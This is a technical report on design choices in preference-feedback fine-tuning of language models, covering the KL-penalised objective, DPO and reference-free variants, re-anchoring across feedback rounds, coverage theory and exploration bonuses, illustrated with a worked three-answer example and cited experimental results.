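# Design choices in preference-feedback fine-tuning of language models

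## How preference-feedback fine-tuning works and what its designers must choose

Preference-feedback fine-tuning trains a language model on people's comparisons between answers. A developer takes a model that has learned to predict text from a large corpus, trains it on example answers, and then trains it on records of which of two answers people preferred. Researchers usually call the process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although one well-known variant doesn't use reinforcement learning. Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and their choices are more consistent than the absolute scores they give.

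Designers must choose which earlier model the new one should stay close to, when to collect new comparisons, and how much weight to give each person's comparisons. All of these decisions arise in handling a single prompt.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Take the prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" It comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it as the running example of their statistical survey. Suppose a contractor writes a good answer to it, naming Cyril Ramaphosa. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to raise the probability of example responses like this one. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi$ for the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The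 SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) of the example from the prompt and the tokens before it, and the loss falls as those predictions improve. The loss does not measure how good or bad the alternatives are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave this as a reason to go beyond imitation, noting that the loss does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking a different synonym.

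Next the developer samples two responses from the SFT model and asks a labeller which they prefer. In the PRISM record, one response was "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second. Unlike in the standard pipeline, these responses came from different models, Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4. Two responses to the same prompt, with a label for which was preferred, make a preference pair, usually written with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one.

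To learn from such pairs, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a score $r$ and the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a single number, that learns these scores from preference pairs by minimising

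$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is small when the preferred answers score well above the rejected ones. The developer can then train the policy to earn high scores, at a price for moving away from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

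Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the SFT model, and preference training penalises the policy for departing from it. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference loses about 0.12 points of reward, roughly the gap between a 50% and a 53% chance of winning a comparison.

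The penalty helps to keep the policy's responses varied and guards against errors in the reward model, which was trained on a limited number of comparisons and can be badly wrong on text unlike them. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model at different values of $\beta$ and had labellers compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to the labellers' preferences. This is overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stops improving or gets worse.

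A response is a string of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot differentiate the objective directly. The standard tool has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, while limiting the size of each update.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, exploited the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which allowed them to replace the score with a ratio of probabilities:

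$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the reward model's loss with $r$ replaced by $\beta$ times the log of how many times likelier the response is under the policy than under the reference. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly produce the largest updates. The loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point lead for the Ramaphosa answer requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to shift by a factor of about 22,000. Spread evenly over a single fifty-token answer, that shift would change each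 token's probability by only about a fifth.

The developer may now sample two responses per prompt from the updated policy, using the South African prompt or new ones, and collect labels again. Each cycle of sampling responses, collecting preferences and updating the policy is called a feedback round. Responses are on-policy data if they come from the policy currently being trained rather than from an older or different model.

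### Where the method came from

The method began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to their choices and trained agents on its scores. This required human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 of their own comparisons, in less than an hour. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and added a KL penalty. Five thousand comparisons, each a choice of the best among four continuations, were enough to give the model's prose a cheerful or a descriptive style. The method worked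 less well for summarisation, where the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source after 60,000 labels. Stiennon and colleagues then used larger models, began from supervised training on Reddit summaries, and supervised their labellers much more closely. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size with supervised training alone. The pipeline described above is essentially the one they used, apart from DPO.

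### The three jobs of the SFT model

In that pipeline the SFT model does several things at once. It is the starting point of preference training, since the policy's parameters begin as a copy of it. It is the reference in the KL penalty. And it samples the first responses that labellers judge. (Developers often build the reward model from it as well.)

Different models can do these three jobs. In the summarisation runs of Ziegler and colleagues, the pretrained GPT-2 did all three, with no supervised training on summaries. For the style tasks they used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on books. The KL penalty was part of the definition of those tasks, because labellers judged style and the penalty was supposed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues drew the summaries for comparison from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the human-written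 references. Developers who use DPO on a public dataset may have no access to the model that produced the responses. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues fit a reference model by running SFT on the preferred responses.

This separation matters when interpreting experiments. If a researcher swaps in a better SFT model and the final policy improves, the cause could be a better starting point, a better anchor or more informative pairs for the labellers. In an early comparison of starting points, Ziegler and colleagues found that preference training from the pretrained model produced summaries of Reddit posts that copied whole sentences 71% of the time, compared with 6% when training started from a supervised model. The summaries from the pretrained start were more accurate, with 26 of 30 free of unsupported statements, compared with 11 of 30 from the supervised start. Labellers also preferred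 the summaries from the pretrained start in 80% of comparisons.

### Reference, rounds and weights

Developers must choose a reference model, and training penalises the policy for departing from it. The reference is usually the SFT model, but developers can also replace it with a newer policy between rounds or during training, which is called re-anchoring. The penalty then restarts from zero, so the policy can move as far again for the same penalty, and the objective no longer measures its distance from the original SFT model.

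*When should the developer collect new preferences?* Offline feedback is collected once, before policy training. Periodic feedback is collected in several separate rounds, and online feedback is collected continuously as the policy changes. (Stiennon and colleagues alternated large batches of labelling with retraining and called this "offline", but it is periodic under the definitions used here.) With offline feedback, the reward model may end up scoring responses unlike any it learned from. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong, where agents trained only on comparisons collected at the start of the run sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

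Early evidence on whether online feedback improves language models was mixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that offline and online feedback worked about equally well on the style tasks. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the online model in 64% of cases according to the paper's results table, but 71% according to its introduction. The online system was also hard to debug, and by the time anyone identified a careless labeller, some of that person's labels could already have been used to train the reward model. The team concluded that collecting labels in batches was the right compromise.

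*How much should each labeller's judgements count?* The losses above contain no term for who gave a label, which looks like equal treatment. It is equal treatment of labels. If labeller $j$ supplies $n_j$ of the $N$ labels, and $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the average loss on that person's labels, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{L}_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{n_j}{N}.$$

The labeller weight $w_j$ is one person's or group's share of influence on the training signal, so setting it is a decision about whose preferences the model should learn. If every labelled pair counts equally, someone who labels 900 pairs has nine times the weight of someone who labels 100. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers provided about 80% of the data. A developer could instead give every person the same total weight,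 but would then rely heavily on the few judgements of those who labelled little.

Designers also weight labellers before training starts. Stiennon and colleagues kept labellers who agreed with the researchers often enough and dismissed the weakest performers, reducing their future weight to zero. They usually collected one label per comparison, although the majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller.

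Labellers can disagree because of carelessness or because their tastes or values differ. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the InstructGPT models, reports that labellers from a screened team of about 40 agreed with one another 73% of the time, but an agreement rate alone cannot separate these causes. If carelessness were the only cause, the choice of how to weight labellers would affect only efficiency. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes everyone shares one preference mechanism. They regard the choice of target (an average, a subgroup's preferences, each individual's, or some robust aggregate) as the central statistical problem, ahead of fitting a richer model.

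### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical theory gives the exact consequences of stated assumptions, such as the assumption that one Bradley-Terry score describes all preferences. Whether labellers behave that way is an empirical question. Training experiments can isolate a cause by changing one choice and holding the rest fixed, but only for the models and tasks tried, and chance differences between runs can hide the effect. In one comparison by Ziegler and colleagues, a model trained on 60,000 labels lost to a model trained on 30,000 in 60% of cases, which they attributed to noise.

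Many experiments on timing replace people with a simulated labeller, a large reward model that supplies the preference labels. This makes labels cost little and lets the experimenter see overoptimisation easily, because the true score is known. It is less certain that the results carry over to people. Christiano and colleagues used an early simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On most of their robot tasks, they found that human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient. Ziegler and colleagues tried a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers, but people preferred the output of a model trained on human choices to that of the classifier-trained model in 77% of cases. A single simulated labeller also has only one set of preferences, so it cannot help designers choose how to weight different labellers' preferences unless the experimenter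 builds in disagreement.

Real raters disagree with one another, and the pool of raters can change over time. The crowdworker pool behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* changed during the project and probably improved, which makes it harder to attribute gains to new rounds of feedback. Raters' approval is also not the same as quality. In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred Reddit summaries from a model that copied sentences from the posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

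Head-to-head comparisons of whole pipelines help a developer choose a recipe, but the recipes usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a win to any one difference. Developers' published recipes are evidence of what organisations chose to do with large models and real budgets, but without a comparison run they do not show how the same model would have turned out with a different reference, schedule or set of weights.

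## Theory of the reference policy and of repeated rounds

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which gives the best policy in terms of the reference policy, the rewards and β. Applying it several times in a row shows what repeated rounds do. Both results assume that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Real networks and finite training runs satisfy neither assumption, so the formulas describe a policy that training moves towards but may never reach.

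### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Now build a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

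Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. If we put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum, and the objective's value there is $\beta \log Z$.

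Suppose an SFT model has only three answers to the question about the South African president. It usually answers "Jacob Zuma", sometimes gives Cyril Ramaphosa's name alone, and rarely gives Ramaphosa's name with advice to check a recent source.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuma | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Ramaphosa | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
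| Ramaphosa, with advice | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.912 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing each of these by their sum gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.35 under the reference to 0.81 at β = 1 and 1.91 at β = 0.25. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.25 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 0.25.

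Even with a perfect reward and perfect optimisation, the wrong answer is still the most common one at β = 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. The best answer starts out 14 times less likely than the worst, so its reward must be $\log 14 \approx 2.6$ points higher for the two to become equally likely, and it is only 2 points higher. At β = 0.25, a difference of 0.66 would be enough.

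A response with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the multiplier is applied to zero. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but they give most responses extremely small ones. At β = 0.05, a response with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ needs a reward only 2.3 points higher to become more likely than one that the reference produces almost every time. No training run would sample that response, so in practice training can reach far fewer responses than the formula allows.

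The SFT model serves as both the reference and the starting point for training, but the optimum given by the formula depends on the reference and not on the policy's starting parameters. If a better starting point improves the final policy while the reference stays the same, then either training must have stopped short of the optimum or the network could not represent it.

### From the optimum to DPO

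The optimum turns a reward into a policy. To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula in the other direction and read a reward off a policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. The unknown term cancels:

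$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability, with the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$. In the example at β = 1, the log ratios of the optimal policy to the reference are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. These are the true rewards minus a constant, so the differences between them equal the differences between the true rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can express any set of Bradley-Terry rewards through these log ratios, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

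To see what the reference does during training, write the policy's margin on a pair as $\Delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, and define $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in the same way for the reference. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\pi - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\;\nabla \Delta_\pi .$$

A gradient descent step on the DPO loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For a given pair, the reference affects only the size of the step, through a weight between 0 and 1, and not its direction. When training starts from the reference, every pair has a weight of one half. A pair's weight shrinks as the policy's log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows relative to the reference's margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weighting could make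 the language model degenerate.

### When the reference favours the rejected response

A deployed model generates from $\pi$ alone, so its outputs depend on $\Delta_\pi$, while the DPO weight depends on $\Delta_\pi - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, study the pairs where this difference matters most, which are those where the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability. They call these pairs pessimistic. On such a pair the weight can become small while the policy still favours the rejected response, which they call premature satisfaction. In their illustration, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy has improved the margin to −1. The rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, but the weight has already fallen to 0.12. It would be 0.73 if it depended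 on the policy's margin alone.

The three-answer example contains almost the same pair. The margin of the advice-giving answer over "Jacob Zuma" is −2.64 under the reference and −0.64 at the optimum for β = 1. The gain is 2, so the weight is again 0.12. According to the Bradley-Terry model, 88% of labels on this pair favour the better answer and 12% favour the other. The first group raises the margin with weight 0.12 and the second lowers it with weight 0.88, so the two effects cancel exactly. DPO therefore stops with "Jacob Zuma" nearly twice as likely as the best answer. This mismatch comes from the KL-penalised objective, which DPO has solved correctly.

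When the reference policy gives the better answer a low probability, that is a useful warning if the reward model is unreliable on unusual responses. If the SFT data simply contained few answers of that kind, the low probability is an accident that preference training ought to correct, but the loss treats both cases the same way.

The size of the effect also depends on β. Yuan and colleagues' illustration uses β = 1, but their controlled experiment uses β = 0.01, where a gain of 2 in the margin leaves the weight at 0.495. The gain would have to be 200 to bring the weight down to 0.12. Differences that large are possible between long responses, because the log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, but the effect is much weaker on short ones.

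### Objectives without a reference

One remedy is to drop the reference. Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen proposed the best-known objective of this kind, SimPO, in 2024:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, so the score is an average log probability per token. The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. Dividing by length stops the loss from penalising long answers for containing more tokens. It also changes the scale of β, which Yuan and colleagues chose from 2 and 10 for SimPO and from 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

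The case for SimPO, which drops the reference policy, is that training works on the probabilities from which the model will generate. Yuan and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that after DPO training, ranking two responses by their implied rewards agrees with ranking them by likelihood only about half the time. With SimPO, developers also don't have to run a second model during training.

If we leave out the division by length and set $\gamma$ to zero, the reference-free loss is exactly the DPO loss with $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = 0$ on every pair, which corresponds to a reference that gives every response the same probability. In the three-answer example, the optimum at β = 1 becomes 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, better than the 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 that the SFT reference gave. But a real model can produce any string of tokens, and a uniform reference gives gibberish the same probability as fluent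 text. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy near fluent text, as an SFT reference would. The policy stays there because training starts from an SFT model and ends before the policy has moved very far.

Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the reference only when it agrees with the label. They replace $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\}$, which leaves DPO unchanged on most pairs and makes the update reference-free on pessimistic ones. (They call the method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. An unrelated method discussed below is also called HyPO.) The clipped loss no longer corresponds to a KL penalty with any single reference policy, because the reference margin now depends on which response won. Suppose the reference favours response A over B by a margin of 3 and labellers are evenly split. DPO would leave the margin at 3. With clipping and β = 1, it settles at 1.5,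 so evenly split labels weaken the reference's preference. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference is right, their method pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does.

They measured how common pessimistic pairs are by computing $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ across UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, for three models built on Llama-3-8B. Stronger references gave fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of pairs were still pessimistic when the reference had already been trained with SimPO. They did not correct for length, and longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, so some of these pairs may be pessimistic only because the preferred answer was longer.

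They then trained Llama-3-8B from the same SFT checkpoint with DPO and with the clipped loss, keeping all other settings the same. The preferred response was the more likely one in 55.9% of held-out pairs after DPO and 60.4% after training with the clipped loss. They also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 baseline. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

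| Training of Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO plus an SFT term on preferred responses | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| DPO with clipped reference margin | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 30.7% | 26.2% |
| Clipping and an added margin | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| Clipping, an added margin and a SimPO-trained reference | 34.7% | 33.6% |

Clipping alone beat DPO by 4.5 points on the length-controlled measure, which is good evidence that pessimistic pairs were limiting DPO's performance in this setting. SimPO did better than clipping alone on one measure and worse on the other. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across its main tests, is for the full method in the last row. Most of that method's additional gain came from the SimPO-trained reference, which raised the length-controlled win rate from 29.3% to 34.7%.

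### Re-anchoring between rounds

A reference that has already had preference training has some of the reward built into its probabilities. Re-anchoring between rounds builds it in deliberately. Let $r_i$ be the reward model in round $i$ and keep β the same throughout. The first round produces a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\, e^{r_1/\beta}$. The second takes that policy as its reference and multiplies by $e^{r_2/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds the exponents have added up:

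$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reward is the same in every round, the exponent after $k$ rounds is $kr/\beta$, the same as after a single round with coefficient $\beta/k$. In the example, a second re-anchored round at β = 1 moves the probabilities from 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 to 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. After four rounds they are 0.004, 0.084 and 0.912, the same as after one round at β = 0.25. This can happen without any new information from the labellers, since the policy moves only because the penalty restarts.

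A developer who measures divergence only from the current reference can miss how far the model has drifted from the original SFT model. In the second round, the divergence from the current reference is only 0.28, about the same as in the first round, but the divergence from the SFT model has grown from 0.25 to 1.1. If the reward stays fixed, further rounds push all the probability towards the highest-scoring answer that had nonzero probability under the SFT model.

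The alternative is to keep the SFT model as the reference throughout, as Li, Oh and Li (2025) do in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. Each round adds new comparisons to the old ones, refits the reward model on all of them and optimises against the original reference. The optimum after round $k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}$ and depends only on the latest reward model. Repeating a round with the same reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so the example stays at 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

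The two schemes also differ in whether early mistakes affect the final policy. Suppose the first reward model wrongly gives the best answer a score of 0 and the second gives it the correct score of 2. With a fixed reference, the first model's mistake has no effect on the final policy, and the best answer ends with a probability of 0.21. With re-anchoring it ends with 0.13, compared with 0.52 if both reward models had been right. Re-anchoring in effect averages the reward models and applies the average with a weaker penalty. Errors that vary independently from round to round partly cancel, but an error that all the reward models share is amplified as much as the true reward. Reward models fitted to overlapping data by the same team are likely to share many errors, so overoptimisation is a real danger.

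Four re-anchored rounds are equivalent to one round with a quarter of the penalty only while the reward stays the same. In that case, a developer could choose a smaller β at the start instead. But between rounds, the developer can collect comparisons on answers that have only just become common and correct the reward model before the policy moves again. A fixed reference allows the same correction, but β then sets the total distance the policy can move. TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, reached 31.8% in the AlpacaEval tests above, compared with 24.3% for DPO.

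### Coverage and the value of new comparisons

The argument for collecting new comparisons is that a reward model learns most about the responses in its training pairs. In the example, a developer who samples 1,000 pairs of answers from the SFT model can expect only 95 to compare the advice-giving answer with a different one. After one round at β = 1, about 333 of 1,000 pairs would do so. If optimisation continues, that answer comes to dominate the policy, and errors in its score matter more and more. The new round of comparisons supplies evidence about that answer.

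Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study the related question of coverage, or how well the responses in a dataset represent those a policy might produce. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that no policy gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. Since a policy could put all its probability on one response, every response must have a reference probability of at least $1/C$. They prove that DPO is not guaranteed to approach the optimum without this condition. If it holds, and DPO's implied rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses drawn from the reference, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

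This guarantee is vacuous for language models because $C$ is at least the number of possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ different fifty-token responses.

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs only local coverage, meaning the ratio must stay bounded only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. The reference has zero KL penalty, so the optimal policy's gain in reward over the reference must be at least as large as its penalty. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$, so the divergence cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. Song and colleagues use this bound to prove the same form of guarantee as for DPO, with a smaller constant in place of $C$.

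DPO has no such limit, because its loss depends on the policy's probabilities only for responses in the dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the DPO loss as imposing the KL constraint implicitly, through its use of the reference, but Song and colleagues construct a case in which this implicit constraint fails. Suppose the reference never produces one of three responses, and DPO's implied rewards for the other two are both slightly too low. The policy then gives those two too little probability and the remainder goes to the third, which makes the KL divergence infinite. If the implied rewards are 0.05 too low, the third response receives 5% of the probability at β = 1 and 39% at β = 0.1.

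These theorems rely on several assumptions that do not hold in practice. They assume that one bounded Bradley-Terry reward describes all preferences, which rules out circular preferences and labellers who want different things. They also assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy, which is often untrue of public datasets, and that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum of its objective. The failure of DPO is a worst-case result. Some policy that fits the data well behaves badly, but ordinary training may not find it. The guarantee for reinforcement learning is also weak at realistic settings. With scores between −2 and 2 and β = 0.05, it allows a divergence of up to 80, and Song and colleagues note that the coverage constant can grow exponentially with the divergence.

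Their experiments support the mechanism more directly. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate under a GPT-4 judge from 44.4% to 50.5%, averaged over three training runs. The preference labels were the same, so the gain came from controlling the policy on its own responses. The win rate was still lower than published results for PPO.

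Training can still work with poor coverage, because a network that learns about one response also changes its behaviour on similar ones. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the second lies exactly halfway between the first and the third in the model's features. The model starts by giving each response a probability of one third, and its data compare only the first two. If labellers prefer the second, training raises the probability of the third most, because it lies further in the same direction. The probabilities might become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so even the preferred response becomes less likely. This is the right outcome if the third response is the best but a serious error if it is worse than the second, and finding out which is true requires a comparison that includes the third.

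### Whether reinforcement learning adds information

Song and colleagues call reinforcement learning "online" because it samples responses from the current policy. But in this report's terms the feedback is offline, because the reward model that scores those responses was trained once, on a fixed set of labels. Song and colleagues count the iterative method of Wei Xiong and colleagues (2024) among the methods that also collect new preference labels, and leave the analysis of such methods to later work.

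In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Gokul Swamy and colleagues ask how sampling more responses can help when nobody labels them. They argue that on-policy sampling cannot add information that the labels lack, and that passing the labels through a reward model can only lose information. They find the most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. When it is, a developer can learn a simple reward model from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models. DPO searches all policies, so it needs more data to find an equally good one.

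The two accounts are compatible. Song and colleagues assume that both methods have equally accurate rewards and find that they differ in how well they control the policy away from the data. Swamy and colleagues give a reason why the rewards might not be equally accurate. Neither account weakens the case for new feedback rounds, because new human comparisons contain information that the old labels lacked. But the accounts do mean that PPO beating DPO on a fixed dataset is poor evidence for collecting preferences more often.

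### Exploration between rounds

Sampling from the latest policy becomes less informative as that policy concentrates on one answer. After one round at β = 0.25 in the example, the best answer accounts for 91% of responses, so most pairs contain two copies of it. Only about 160 in 1,000 pairs match it with a different answer, compared with 333 at β = 1. If there were a still better answer that the policy almost never produced, more rounds of the same kind would be unlikely to find it.

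Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the general trade-off of online learning. A learner that can't collect new data is limited by what its dataset covers, while one that can must balance taking actions that look good on existing data against trying actions it has little data on. They caution that precise results on how much data is needed exist only for relatively basic settings. Their monograph mostly treats problems with finitely many situations and actions and no generalisation between them, which is far from the setting of a language model.

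A small β makes the problem worse. Suppose one response's reward is one point higher than that of every other response. The KL-penalised optimum gives that response more than half of the probability if its reference probability exceeds about $e^{-1/\beta}$. This threshold is one in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and one in 485 million at β = 0.05. A developer sampling from the reference policy may need about that many samples to see such a response. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Xie and colleagues (2024) that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$ when exploration relies only on the policy's randomness.

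Exploration bonuses are meant to raise the estimated reward of responses that the policy has rarely tried, so that it tries them sooner. In the version that Li and colleagues examine, the developer still fits the reward model to the labels, but adds a bonus for reward models under which the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective is higher.

Li and colleagues prove that, as formulated, this bonus has no effect on the policy. This is because the best achievable value in the closed-form solution is $\beta \log Z(x)$, and adding the same amount to every reward score for a prompt raises this value without changing the fit to the labels or the resulting policy. With several other divergences in place of KL, the bonus does affect the policy but pulls it towards responses that the reference policy already produces often. Published methods based on this idea have still worked to some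 extent, because their implementations depart from the formula in ways that restore some exploration.

Their replacement adds a reference-dependent term that cancels this pull. One version under the KL penalty lowers the policy's probability on responses drawn from the reference, which frees probability for rarer ones. In practice, they apply it only to rejected responses to avoid suppressing good answers.

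They tested three versions over three feedback rounds, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated labeller. Under the KL penalty, Llama-3-8B trained by repeated DPO with no bonus won 73.1% of comparisons with the base model, and the new bonuses raised this to between 74.3% and 75.0%. With a Mistral model, the win rate rose from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%. The original bonus, implemented as written, matched the results without a bonus to the last reported digit, as the proof predicts. Two of the three earlier published methods did worse on Llama than using no bonus.

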